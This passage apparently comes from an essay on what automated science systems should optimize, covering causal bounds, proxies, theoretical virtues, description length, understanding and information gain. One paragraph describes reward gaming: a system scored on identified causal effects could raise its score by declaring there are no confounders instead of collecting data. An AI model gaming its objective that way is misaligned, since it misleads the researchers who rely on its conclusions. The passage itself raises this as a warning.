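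Physical knowledge rules out models directly. If laboratories recorded X a year before disease Y could have begun, Y cannot have caused X. Conservation laws and symmetries exclude families of equations. Programs that recover laws of motion from data often assume that a system's rate of change is a combination of a few terms from a known list, such as x, x² and sin x. They also need measurements of the right variables, under conditions varied enough to separate the terms. According to McCormick, such programs succeed because of these restrictions, and flexibility alone would not be enough.

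All these methods add an assumption, a new kind of data or both. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines causal inference as requiring assumptions beyond those that are enough for studying associations.

### Bounds in place of a single answer

Researchers can give some answer to a causal question even when the effect is not identified. Suppose doctors treat half of a large group of patients, and 80% of the treated patients and 50% of the untreated patients recover. The naive estimate of the treatment's effect is the difference, 0.30, but the doctors may have chosen to treat patients who would have done well anyway.

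Give each patient two potential outcomes: Y(1), which is 1 if the patient would recover with treatment and 0 otherwise, and Y(0), the same without treatment. The average effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The records contain Y(1) only for treated patients and Y(0) only for the others. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski proposed filling each gap with the most extreme values possible, a derivation that *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out. If everyone had received treatment, the recovery rate would have been

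E[Y(1)] = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × (unknown rate between 0 and 1)

which lies between 0.40 and 0.90. If nobody had received it, the rate would have been

E[Y(0)] = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × (unknown rate between 0 and 1)

which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The average effect is therefore at least 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35 and at most 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.

For an outcome between 0 and 1, this interval always has width 1 and always contains zero, as *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes. So records alone can never show, by this method, that a treatment helps. They do halve the range, since without any data the effect could be anything from −1 to 1. A larger sample locates the two ends more precisely but does not bring them together. Only assumptions do that:

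| Assumption | Range for the average effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| The treatment harms nobody | 0 to 0.65 |
| It harms nobody, and the treated patients were at least as likely to recover as the others, with or without treatment | 0 to 0.30 |
| A coin decided who received it | 0.30 |

If doctors favoured healthier patients for treatment, for instance, the naive estimate is an upper bound on the effect. Moving down such a table requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusion less credible. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

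An instrument can narrow the range of possible effects without reducing it to a point. Imagine two hospitals with similar patients. One treats 90% of them, and 80% of those recover, so the recovery rate under universal treatment is between 0.72 and 0.82. The other treats only 10%, and half of its untreated patients recover, so the recovery rate with no treatment is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the patients are alike, both ranges hold for both hospitals, and the effect is between 0.17 and 0.37. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the result an intersection bound, because the answer must lie within every group's range. Neither hospital has to assign treatment at random, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that their patients are alike.

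Researchers can also loosen an assumption by degrees. They often defend a doubtful assumption as an approximation without specifying how close it needs to be. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes Manski and Pepper's proposal to replace each exact equality with a limit, so that two quantities may differ by up to a stated δ. Suppose that, given the same care, the treated and untreated patients in the original example would have had recovery rates within δ of each other. With δ = 0.1, the effect is between 0.20 and 0.40. The lower end reaches zero when δ = 0.30. Readers can therefore accept that the treatment helps only if they doubt that doctors' selection of patients could have produced a difference that large.

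### Indirect measurements

The gene example assumed that the system could measure X, but many sciences measure only something related to X. Mendel, for instance, recorded the shape and colour of peas but never saw the hereditary factors behind them. McCormick calls such measurements proxies, and argues that researchers who use AI on them should prioritise identifying structure over more complex models. This structure combines restrictions on the mechanism, restrictions on how the mechanism produces the proxies, and data collected under conditions where rival mechanisms would look different.

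The argument starts from a deliberately easy case. Let S₁, …, S_B be hidden drivers, each with its own block of proxies, and let each block reflect its driver perfectly: X_b = f_b(S_b), with no noise and with f_b invertible, so that the proxies never lose information. Proposition 1 states that the proxies still determine each driver only up to an invertible relabelling. For any invertible function g_b, one can replace the driver with S̃_b = g_b(S_b) and replace the measurement with f_b ∘ g_b⁻¹, which undoes the relabelling and then measures as before. The proxies come out exactly the same. (The order of the drivers may be arbitrary as well, if nothing labels them.)

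For example, a gauge that reads 0, 1 and 2 for three samples could be showing the base-10 logarithm of a driver whose concentration is 1, 10 and 100 units, or it could be directly showing a driver whose values are 0, 1 and 2. These two explanations imply different effects from adding one unit of the driver, and a law that is a straight line under one is a curve under the other.

Proposition 2 extends the result to noisy measurements. Suppose a driver with value s produces readings with distribution K_b(x | s), and the noise is independent across blocks once the drivers are fixed. If we relabel s as g_b(s) and define a new measurement process that produces the same distribution of readings from g_b(s) as the old one did from s, the distribution of the observed readings does not change. No statistical treatment of the noise can therefore remove the ambiguity.

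On their own, these propositions prove less than McCormick's broader thesis. A relabelling keeps the drivers separate, so we can still use the proxies to determine, for example, whether two drivers are independent. The propositions also don't produce a case where the same proxies fit both "S₁ causes S₂" and the reverse; that comes from the correlation of 0.6 and the hierarchy theorem. They do show that poor instruments are not the source of the problem, since we could have a perfect gauge and still not know what it measures.

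McCormick's historical example involves real rival theories. In the nineteenth century many physicians thought that miasma, or bad air, caused epidemic disease. Foul smells, damp ground and crowding did predict outbreaks. Reformers who believed the theory cleaned up cities, and health often improved, so the theory had passed a sort of intervention test. But sewage carries both smells and microbes, so germ theory fitted the same facts. Researchers settled the question by finding situations that separated the two possible causes, such as neighbours who drew water from different sources, and by isolating and culturing the microbes. Counting more cases in smelly districts could not have settled it, because both theories predicted those cases.

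More flexible models can make the difficulty worse. Data with hundreds of variables usually lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, because the variables move together. Functions that make the same predictions on that surface, and so for every case like those observed, can make different predictions off it, which is often where an intervention would put the system. A richer class of functions contains more of these alternatives. McCormick does not oppose complex models as such, and counts AlphaFold 2 as a success because it combined a complex model with a narrow question, geometric constraints and blind tests.

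### Is the standard too strict?

Much good science is done without identified causal claims, and a system that reported nothing until every causal question was settled would be of little use. McCormick agrees, and requires identification only for claims to have discovered a mechanism that holds under intervention. Forecasts are exempt, and Koopmans had already exempted them where the structure behind the data will stay the same. Evidence that doesn't identify a cause can still rule out candidate explanations, bound an effect or guide the next experiment, as long as researchers label it correctly.

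Even a range as wide as −0.35 to 0.65 may give a doctor enough to act on. Suppose the doctor has to treat everyone or no one. Treating everyone could lead to at most 35 fewer recoveries per 100 patients than treating no one, while treating no one could forgo as many as 65. A doctor who wants to limit the worst possible regret should therefore treat everyone, and can do so without claiming that the treatment works. Other attitudes to risk would lead to other choices, so the bounds alone don't determine the decision.

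### Will scale settle it?

A more ambitious objection is that larger models with more and better data will converge on the true mechanism. McCormick replies with a short proof. If two mechanisms imply the same distribution of data but different answers to a question, any procedure for answering it has the same probability of giving any given answer under both mechanisms. The probabilities of the two answers cannot add up to more than 1, so under at least one of the mechanisms the procedure is wrong at least half the time, regardless of sample size or computing power.

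*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of systems, answering questions about interventions requires more information than even infinite observational data supply, and the shortfall grows with the square of the system's size. The paper gives this as one reason why training a model to predict observations need not teach it what interventions do. These systems were built to be difficult, so the result does not indicate how large the gap is in a typical laboratory's data.

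The objection is right that better data can help, because McCormick's proof applies only to more data of the same kind. Once a data set includes new environments, experiments or measurements closer to the cause, the rival mechanisms may no longer imply the same distribution. This is a serious concession in the case of language models, because their training text includes reports of many experiments. A model trained on a report of a randomized drug trial has evidence about the effect of giving the drug, even if it only learned to predict words. But it cannot get such evidence from a new observational data set that lacks it, however thorough the analysis. McCormick asks researchers to state which new variation should separate the mechanisms and then test whether it does.

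### Can simplicity choose?

Programming a system to choose the simplest theory that fits, as scientists often do, would not settle the gene example. "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" have the same number of equations and parameters, so they are equally simple. Both are simpler than the model with a hidden factor, so the system would choose wrongly if there is a hidden factor. Simplicity also depends on how a variable is expressed, since a law that is simple for a concentration may be complicated for its logarithm.

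Simplicity is a better guide to causation when there are more variables. Suppose that X and Z are uncorrelated but each is correlated with Y. If Y caused X, whatever connects Z to Y would also connect Z to X, unless some effects happened to cancel exactly. An analyst who assumes no such coincidences can conclude, without an experiment, that Y causes neither X nor Z. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that such assumptions, which they call arguably mild, often make it possible to recover parts of the causal structure from observations.

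McCormick answers that a preference for simplicity is itself an identifying assumption, and often a good one, so it belongs in A with the others. A system that relies on this preference should report how it defines simplicity, which rival theories it rejected only because they were less simple, and what observation would show that the simpler theory is wrong.

### What if nobody can test the assumptions?

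The hardest objection to this view is that identification only moves the uncertainty into the assumptions. A claim identified under an untestable assumption may deserve no more trust than a guess. For example, nobody can confirm that an analyst has measured every common cause of X and Y.

Data can test some assumptions once others are in place. An instrument has to move the cause, and researchers can check this directly. If they assume that rainfall and a transport strike each shift supply but not demand, they can use each one to estimate how buyers respond to price. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one of the assumptions is false. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Koopmans saw that such tests always leave some assumptions untested, and that the analyst can usually choose which. He also thought that no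 model builder really believes the equations are exactly true.

Inferring a cause from an accurate predictor also means assuming that no hidden factor explains the association. That assumption is just as untestable and less visible. Stating an assumption lets critics challenge it and, if it is also quantified, as with δ, work out how badly it would have to fail to overturn the conclusion.

There is good reason to require automated science systems to state their assumptions, but identification is not safe to maximize. Adding an assumption can shrink the identified set whether or not the assumption is true. A system rewarded for the number of causal effects it identifies could raise its score without collecting any data, by declaring that there are no confounders. Someone still has to judge whether the assumptions are credible, because the definition of identification doesn't include a test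 for that.

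## The case for optimizing explanation

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the products of every chemical reaction and the outcome of every particle physics experiment. Scientists would use it constantly but would still want to know how it arrived at its answers. They would want to know this even if the oracle answered questions about interventions, because a chemist could find out what any change to a reaction would do, one query at a time, without learning what the answers had in common.

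On the third view, science aims at theories that explain and that people can understand, so an automated science system should look for theories with virtues such as simplicity and scope.

### Lists of virtues

The best-known list comes from *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a 1973 lecture by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a good theory is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing observations, and consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories in related fields. It has broad scope, reaching well beyond the cases that prompted it. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated. And it is fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to connections they had missed.

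Kuhn thought scientists share these values but can reasonably disagree about how to apply them. The oxygen theory of burning explained how weights change in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory hardly addressed. But only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more. Astronomers could likewise judge simplicity in two ways. Copernicus's system took about as much work as Ptolemy's to calculate where a planet would be on a given night. But it needed only one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

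Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, expands the list to twelve and sorts them into four classes:

| Class | Virtues |
|---|---|
| Evidential | Fitting the evidence; naming causes that could plausibly produce the effects; explanatory depth |
| Coherential | Freedom from contradiction; parts that belong together, with nothing tacked on to rescue the theory; agreement with other well-supported beliefs |
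| Aesthetic | Beauty; simplicity; unification |
| Diachronic (shown over time) | Surviving tests; leading to further discoveries; guiding practical action |

Explanatory depth matters most for comparing this view with its rivals. Keas, following the philosophers Hitchcock and Woodward, measures a theory's depth by the range of what-if questions it can answer about the same phenomenon. Under Galileo's law of free fall, objects near the ground accelerate at a constant rate, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Newton's theory is deeper. It gives the rate as GM/r², where M is the Earth's mass, r is the distance from its centre and G is a constant, so it also covers an object dropped from 400 kilometres up, where the rate is about 8.7, and an imaginary Earth with twice the mass. Newton's theory also explains tides and orbits, but Keas counts that separately, as unification. A deep theory in this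 sense is close to what the second view requires, since many what-if questions are about interventions.

Douglas, in *The Value of Cognitive Values*, separates minimal criteria for a theory from features that are merely desirable. A theory that contradicts itself or the evidence has failed, whatever else it offers. Simplicity and scope are desirable, but their value depends on whether they describe the theory alone or its relation to the evidence. Simplicity in the theory itself has the practical benefit of making it easier to work with. If the theory is simple relative to the variety of evidence it accounts for, Douglas counts that as real assurance that it is on the right track. An automated science system should therefore treat consistency and fit with the evidence as requirements, and not let a high score for elegance make up for failing them.

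### Inference to the best explanation

A doctor who sees a rash, a fever and white spots inside the cheeks concludes that the child has measles, because measles would explain all three. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Peter Lipton, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea, presents it in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) as an account of how scientists judge how evidence bears on a theory when logic alone does not settle it.

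The "best" explanation can mean either the likeliest one, which the evidence most supports, or the loveliest one, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power" is very likely true, but it is useless because it only restates the effect. A theory about how opium acts on nerve cells would be much lovelier but could easily be wrong.

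If "best" meant likeliest, following the rule would mean believing whatever is most probable, which doesn't help anyone work out what is probable. The rule is informative only if people can judge an explanation's loveliness first and use that to judge its likeliness. A system could then score hypotheses by how much they would explain and propose the highest scorer as probably true. This is safe only if lovelier explanations are more likely to be true.

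### Turning a virtue into a number

A program also needs a way to combine the virtues. Suppose that accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three virtues favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so majority voting produces a cycle. The philosopher Samir Okasha used Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to argue that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can turn such rankings into one overall ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies that the problem disappears if we take seriously the personal judgment that Kuhn allowed for. Even if that is right, a programmer still has to specify a rule for combining the rankings.

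One way out is to measure virtues on a common scale instead of only ranking theories by them. Description length does this for accuracy and simplicity. Imagine sending a table of measurements to a colleague in as few bits as possible. You first send an equation, then the errors that the colleague must add to the equation's predictions to recover the data. A complicated equation takes longer to send but leaves smaller errors. For equations with k fitted coefficients, n measurements and mean squared error MSE, the total is roughly

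length in bits = (k/2)·log₂ n + (n/2)·log₂ MSE + constant

Each coefficient takes ½ log₂ n bits to encode because n measurements determine it only to within about 1/√n, and there is no point in sending digits beyond that precision.

Suppose a system has stretched a spring by various amounts x and measured the force F. It compares Hooke's law, F = ax, with the cubic equation F = ax + cx³. In suitable units, Hooke's law has a mean squared error of 1.00 and the cubic equation has 0.97. With 100 measurements, the extra coefficient takes 3.3 bits to encode and saves 2.2 bits in encoding the errors, so the total description is 1.1 bits shorter with Hooke's law. If the mean squared errors stay the same with 1,000 measurements, the coefficient takes 5.0 bits and saves 22.0, so the description is 17 bits shorter with the cubic equation.

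Statisticians more often use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k·ln n + n·ln MSE

This is the same total without the constant, multiplied by about 1.39, so it ranks the equations identically. With 100 measurements, Hooke's law scores 4.6 and the longer equation 6.2, where lower is better. The score also approximates a probability. If the two equations start out equally credible, each bit of difference doubles the odds in favor of the equation with the lower total. The 1.1-bit difference at 100 measurements gives Hooke's law odds of only about 2 to 1, whereas the 17-bit difference at 1,000 gives the longer equation odds of more than 100,000 to 1.

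A system that optimized prediction would keep the cubic term that BIC rejects. Akaike's criterion, which estimates error on new data, adds a penalty of 2 per coefficient instead of ln n. With 100 measurements, the longer equation gets the better score, 1.0 against 2.0 for Hooke's law. Both choices are reasonable, because a forecaster can include a term that is probably a little useful, while someone who intends to state a law wants stronger evidence before adding to it.

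In symbolic regression, a program searches for the form of the equation as well as its coefficients. *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, a chapter by the computer scientist Sašo Džeroski, describes the method that made the term popular in the 1990s. The program stores each equation as a tree, swaps branches between trees, alters some at random, and keeps the equations that fit the data well. On its own, this produces enormous equations that reproduce the noise, so programs also penalize size, commonly by counting the symbols in the tree. Hooke's law has three (a, x and a multiplication sign) and the longer equation has nine. If the program minimizes MSE + λ × (number of symbols), the longer equation has the lower total only when λ is below 0.005. Since the data do not determine λ, many programs report the most accurate equation of each size and leave the choice to a scientist, who looks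 for the point after which more symbols add little accuracy.

A short equation can fit the data without explaining them. Džeroski's group used a program to find equations for the growth of algae in the Venice Lagoon. The equations fitted the observations, but ecologists could not connect the terms with any process they recognized, such as nutrient uptake or grazing. The group then restricted a program's search to equations built from a library of plausible ecological processes and applied it to a Danish lake. Ecologists received those equations better, but a program restricted in this way cannot discover a process that is missing from its library.

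Researchers have written formulas for other virtues too. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures unification by how much better an explanation H predicts the observations together than one by one. For two observations it is the average of

log₂ [ P(x₁, x₂ | H) / (P(x₁ | H) · P(x₂ | H)) ]

Suppose two symptoms each occur in half of patients and always occur together. An explanation that treats them as independent gives the pair a probability of 1/4, so its unification is zero. An explanation on which they always occur together gives the pair a probability of 1/2, so its unification is one bit. This measure captures part of what Kuhn meant by bringing order to isolated facts. But the formula contains only probabilities of observations, so it would give the same score to all three explanations of the gene and the disease in the previous section.

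### Krenn and Champion's programme

Krenn and Champion want to go further and translate the aims that drive human scientists, including understanding, curiosity, surprise and interest, into quantities a machine can compute and maximize. The idea grew out of a practical problem in Krenn's research group, which uses programs to design physics experiments. Some of the designs achieve what no human design had, but working out why a design succeeds usually takes weeks.

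The group drew on the work of the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. They hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can recognize the characteristic consequences of a theory of it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a collection of moving molecules can see that squeezing it will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls more often. Since this definition is based on what people can do rather than on a feeling of insight, in principle it applies to machines.

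In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, a program that represents quantum optics experiments as graphs and removes every part the experiment does not need. The researchers could usually see at once why its solutions worked. In one case, after Theseus solved a problem about entangling qubits, the simplest quantum systems, they recognized the underlying structure and extended it to more complicated systems themselves, which is good evidence of understanding by de Regt's standard.

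Researchers cannot always explain what an AI system finds. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational wave detectors, instruments that hundreds of researchers had refined over two or three decades. The program found more than a dozen designs that are more sensitive in theory. After half a year of analysis, the researchers could confirm the calculations but could not identify the underlying idea.

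Other parts of the programme already have computable stand-ins. Programmers make an agent "curious" by rewarding it for actions whose consequences it predicts badly, and such agents have learned to play many computer games without seeing the score. An IBM project called Chef Watson invented recipes by maximizing a combination of novelty and pleasantness. It estimated novelty from how far a new dish shifted the overall distribution of recipes, and pleasantness from data on flavours. Chefs judged many of the results both new and good. Scientific interest has been harder to define. Krenn's group had more than 100 research leaders rate over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, and still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

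Understanding matters most on this view, but nobody has a scalable measure of it. Krenn and Champion have turned de Regt's definition into a test in which a system has to teach what it knows, but they concede that the test does not scale. Theseus's designers did not score understanding either, but chose a form of output that people find easy to understand, which may be more practical for now.

### When the answers are already correct

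The most forceful recent argument for this view comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, widely considered the hardest in mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, called that week perhaps the most consequential in the subject's history. Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that the race to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

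A solution to a famous problem used to be valuable because nobody could find one without new insights and methods, so it was a reliable sign that they existed. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof for years, until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can produce the proof without any of this happening, and a company that rushes to announce it leaves no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. The medallists fear that proofs will arrive faster than people can absorb them, and that students will lose the problems that used to help them develop their skills. Peter Scholze, another signatory, had earlier told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

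This is a stronger case than any from the natural sciences because the answers are not in doubt, so a better proof checker would not address the complaint.

Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign the letter. His *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians. At one end, people want to solve problems and see understanding as the means; at the other, they want understanding and see problems as the means. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both and does not want to call either temperament wrong. But one of his own experiences illustrates the medallists' point. At about 11, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and found that the process always ended in a constant. This didn't help with the theorem, but years later he understood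 the standard treatment of such sequences much better for having played with them.

Other critics were blunter. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish. Doğan argues that it would be odd to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

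There is also a case for discovery without understanding in the natural sciences. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman recall that Jocelyn Bell Burnell found the first pulsar in 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, when she noticed some "scruff" on a chart that she could not explain. Nearly everyone agrees that she discovered pulsars. Duede and Friedman argue that a discovery can consist of either revealing a gap in what people know or filling one. If the enzyme system that the Claude agents found is a discovery, it is of the first kind. A system rewarded only for explanations would have had little reason to report it.

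The declaration makes a good case that people want more from research than correct answers. But it gives no reason to treat a satisfying explanation as a sign of truth, because in mathematics a proof establishes that a result is true, whether or not it also explains the result.

### Do the virtues point to truth?

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what people can observe. In his view, simplicity and explanatory power are good reasons to use a theory, but not to believe what it says about things nobody can observe. His position is a more careful successor to instrumentalism, since it allows that theories make claims about hidden things and that those claims may be true.

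A theory that explains more usually makes more claims, and a set of claims cannot be more probable than any part of it. For example, the claim that low pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings storms cannot be more probable than the claim that the needle's movement and storms are correlated. An explanation can be worth the extra risk of error, but a system overclaims if it reports the explanation with the confidence justified only for the correlation.

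Van Fraassen later added that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. *Why it doesn’t matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive* separates the question of whether any of the available hypotheses is likely to be true from the question of which one is true if any is. Virtues could help answer the second question without helping to answer the first. This is a serious problem for automated science systems. Bisht and colleagues found that leading models tend to propose similar hypotheses, so even a thousand candidates may cover only a narrow range of possibilities.

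Defenders reply that scientists' background knowledge already excludes most bad hypotheses, and that if it is good enough to rank the candidates reliably, it is probably good enough to get a decent one onto the list. This is plausible in a mature field but much less so for an unfamiliar viral enzyme. *Theoretical Virtues, Truth and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* argues instead that science aims at theories with the virtues, and that even those who think it aims at truth should accept this.

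The historical record is mixed. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn notes that nobody would have made those improvements without other reasons to prefer a moving Earth. Simplicity favored the better theory long before accuracy did. Continental drift is a counterexample. Alfred Wegener had matching coastlines and fossils but no plausible force that could move a continent, and geologists held this against the theory for decades. According to Keas, they accepted its successor, plate tectonics, in the late 1960s because of new evidence from the sea floor, while it still lacked an adequate mechanism. If they had insisted on a good causal explanation, they would have kept rejecting a true theory.

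In both cases the virtues were relevant to which theory deserved more work. Philosophers call this the question of pursuit and distinguish it from the question of whether to accept a theory. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) argues that AI may affect pursuit the most, because it changes which projects are practical enough to try. A system can reasonably use simplicity and scope to decide what to test next. Kepler's preference for Copernicus's theory proved fruitful because he then did the work that made the theory accurate.

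### Simple in which language?

A measure of simplicity also depends on which functions the programmer includes. The force that pulls a pendulum back is proportional to the sine of its angle. If a symbolic regression program can use sine, it needs only four symbols to write the law. Given the same data but no sine function, it has to approximate the law with a sum of powers of the angle, and for small swings it would probably return a straight line.

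The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general point with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is first examined before 2030 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2030 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are grue" looks contrived to us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would find "green" contrived, because defining it in their language requires a date.

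Computer scientists partly answer this by defining the complexity of data as the length of the shortest program that produces them. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That limit does not depend on the data, so with enough data the choice of language stops mattering. The 100 measurements in the spring example are too few to guarantee this, because the two equations differed by only 1.1 bits and any translator would be far longer. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) similarly concludes that scientists can legitimately disagree about how complex a hypothesis is, but that most controversies end because accumulating evidence makes the gap in complexity too wide to dispute.

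Another defence of preferring simplicity does not assume that the world is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports an argument by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that learning theory justifies the preference as a means to an end. For example, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time has about one chance in 38,000 of passing 100 independent tests. If a system chooses among 1,000 rules, the chance that one this bad passes is below 3%. If it chooses among a million such rules, about 27 will pass by luck. Simple rules are few, so a system that considers only simple rules is less likely to accept a bad one that passed by luck.

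The argument is sound, but a short list of complicated rules would give the same protection if the system fixed the list in advance. The argument also concerns only errors on more data of the same kind, so it gives no reason to think the simpler of two causal explanations is more likely to be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective* questions appeals to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis. It calls "simplicity" vague and notes that science has found both simplicity and complexity throughout nature.

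### The illusion of understanding

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked volunteers how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then asked them to write out how each one worked. Their ratings fell after they tried. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools could produce the same illusion in scientists. A researcher who reads a machine's fluent explanation may mistake the machine's apparent understanding for their own. Messeri and Crockett also warned that scientists may come to favour the questions AI tools handle well while believing they are exploring every possibility, and that scientists could end up producing more while understanding less.

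Language models make this worse because they write good explanations whether or not they can apply them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) describes how GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that it did not rhyme. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably fill that gap correctly, but a correct explanation is still weak evidence that whoever gave it can apply it.

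Ting and colleagues doubt that language models understand which connections would advance a field, but leave open whether this is only a technical limitation. They are less worried about opaque tools in themselves. Twenty years ago, some astronomers said that colleagues who relied on computer simulations weren't doing real theory. Astronomers have since learned where to trust simulations and how to check them against observations, and now accept them as part of how they understand galaxies.

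De Regt's definition suggests a way to detect the illusion. Before running any calculation, the researcher should use the explanation to predict roughly what will happen in a case it was not written for, such as a heavier planet or a lake with no grazing animals. Someone who has only enjoyed reading the explanation often can't do this. If the prediction is clear but wrong, the researcher may have fully understood an explanation that is false.

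## The case for optimizing information gain or surprise

Predictive fit, identification and explanatory virtue are standards for judging an answer. They are less useful for deciding what to ask, and that choice matters a great deal when a system could run a thousand experiments but has money for only ten. The fourth view is that an automated science system should do whatever it would learn the most from, and should be scored by how much its beliefs change.

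### What an experiment would teach

Let p(h) be the probability that a system gives to hypothesis h before it runs experiment x, and p(h | x, y) the probability it gives after seeing outcome y. The Bayesian surprise of the outcome is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

surprise(y) = Σ p(h | x, y) · log₂ [ p(h | x, y) / p(h) ]

The sum runs over the hypotheses and gives an answer in bits, which is zero if the beliefs have not moved. A system can calculate surprise only once it has the result. To choose between experiments beforehand, it averages the surprise over the possible outcomes, weighting each by how likely it thinks that outcome is:

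expected information gain(x) = Σ p(y | x) · surprise(y)

Suppose a system gives even odds to the hypotheses that the barometer's needle causes storms and that air pressure causes both the storms and the needle's movement. The system can wait for the next low reading and record whether a storm comes, or it can hold the needle at "low" on a randomly chosen day.

| Experiment | Chance of a storm if the needle causes storms | Chance of a storm if pressure causes both | Expected information gain |
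|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a low reading | 75% | 75% | 0 bits |
| Hold the needle at "low" | 75% | 19% | 0.24 bits |

If the system holds the needle, it expects a storm with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.19, or 0.47. A storm would raise its belief in the needle hypothesis from 50% to 80%, a surprise of 0.27 bits. A calm day would lower that belief to 24%, a surprise of 0.21 bits. The average surprise, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.24 bits.

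Waiting has no expected information gain because the hypotheses make the same prediction, even though nobody knows whether the storm will come. Information gain therefore differs from unpredictability. Random static has no expected information gain if every hypothesis predicts it equally badly, but an agent rewarded for outcomes it predicts badly could watch it forever.

### Trying cases that separate rival ideas

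One of the better arguments for this view comes from a result about program search. In an evolutionary coding agent, a language model repeatedly edits the programs that have scored best. In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask when such an agent can identify which idea improved its programs. They use "idea" to mean a property that quite different programs can share, such as a way of choosing a starting point or a final refinement step.

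Suppose every program the agent has tried contains both of those ideas, the starting point and the refinement step, or neither, and the programs with both score higher. Either idea could be responsible, and running more programs of the same two kinds will not show which. Suppose also that the best possible program is different under the two explanations, and in each case beats every other program by at least Δ. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent that never tries one idea without the other will, under at least one explanation, fall short of the best score by at least Δ/2 on average. The reasoning is the same as in McCormick's proof about rival mechanisms, since the agent sees the same scores under either explanation.

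The situation arises easily, because an agent that keeps copying its best programs soon has a population in which every program contains the ideas those programs share. An agent that maximizes information gain has good reason to run a program with only one of the ideas, but an agent that maximizes its score has little reason to, because the program may well score worse than the current best.

The ExpEvolve system looks for such contrasts. A language model compares programs with very different scores and proposes ideas that might account for the gap. The system then asks for new programs with one of those ideas added or removed. When progress stalls, it tells the model to avoid whatever the best programs have in common. On 11 mathematical tasks, with 200 programs per run, its average final scores beat those of two rival systems in most settings. This is decent evidence that contrasts help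 a search, but weaker evidence that the named ideas cause the higher scores, since a model told to add one idea may also change other things in the program.

### How AutoDiscovery works

AutoDiscovery, the best-known system to use surprise as its objective, comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Users give it a dataset but no research question. It generates hypotheses, writes code to test them on the data, and uses the results to generate more.

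Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe how it measures belief. Before each test, the system shows a language model the hypothesis alone and asks whether it is true, 30 times over. The answers vary because the model samples its words at random. If k of the n answers are "true", the system represents the model's prior belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability:

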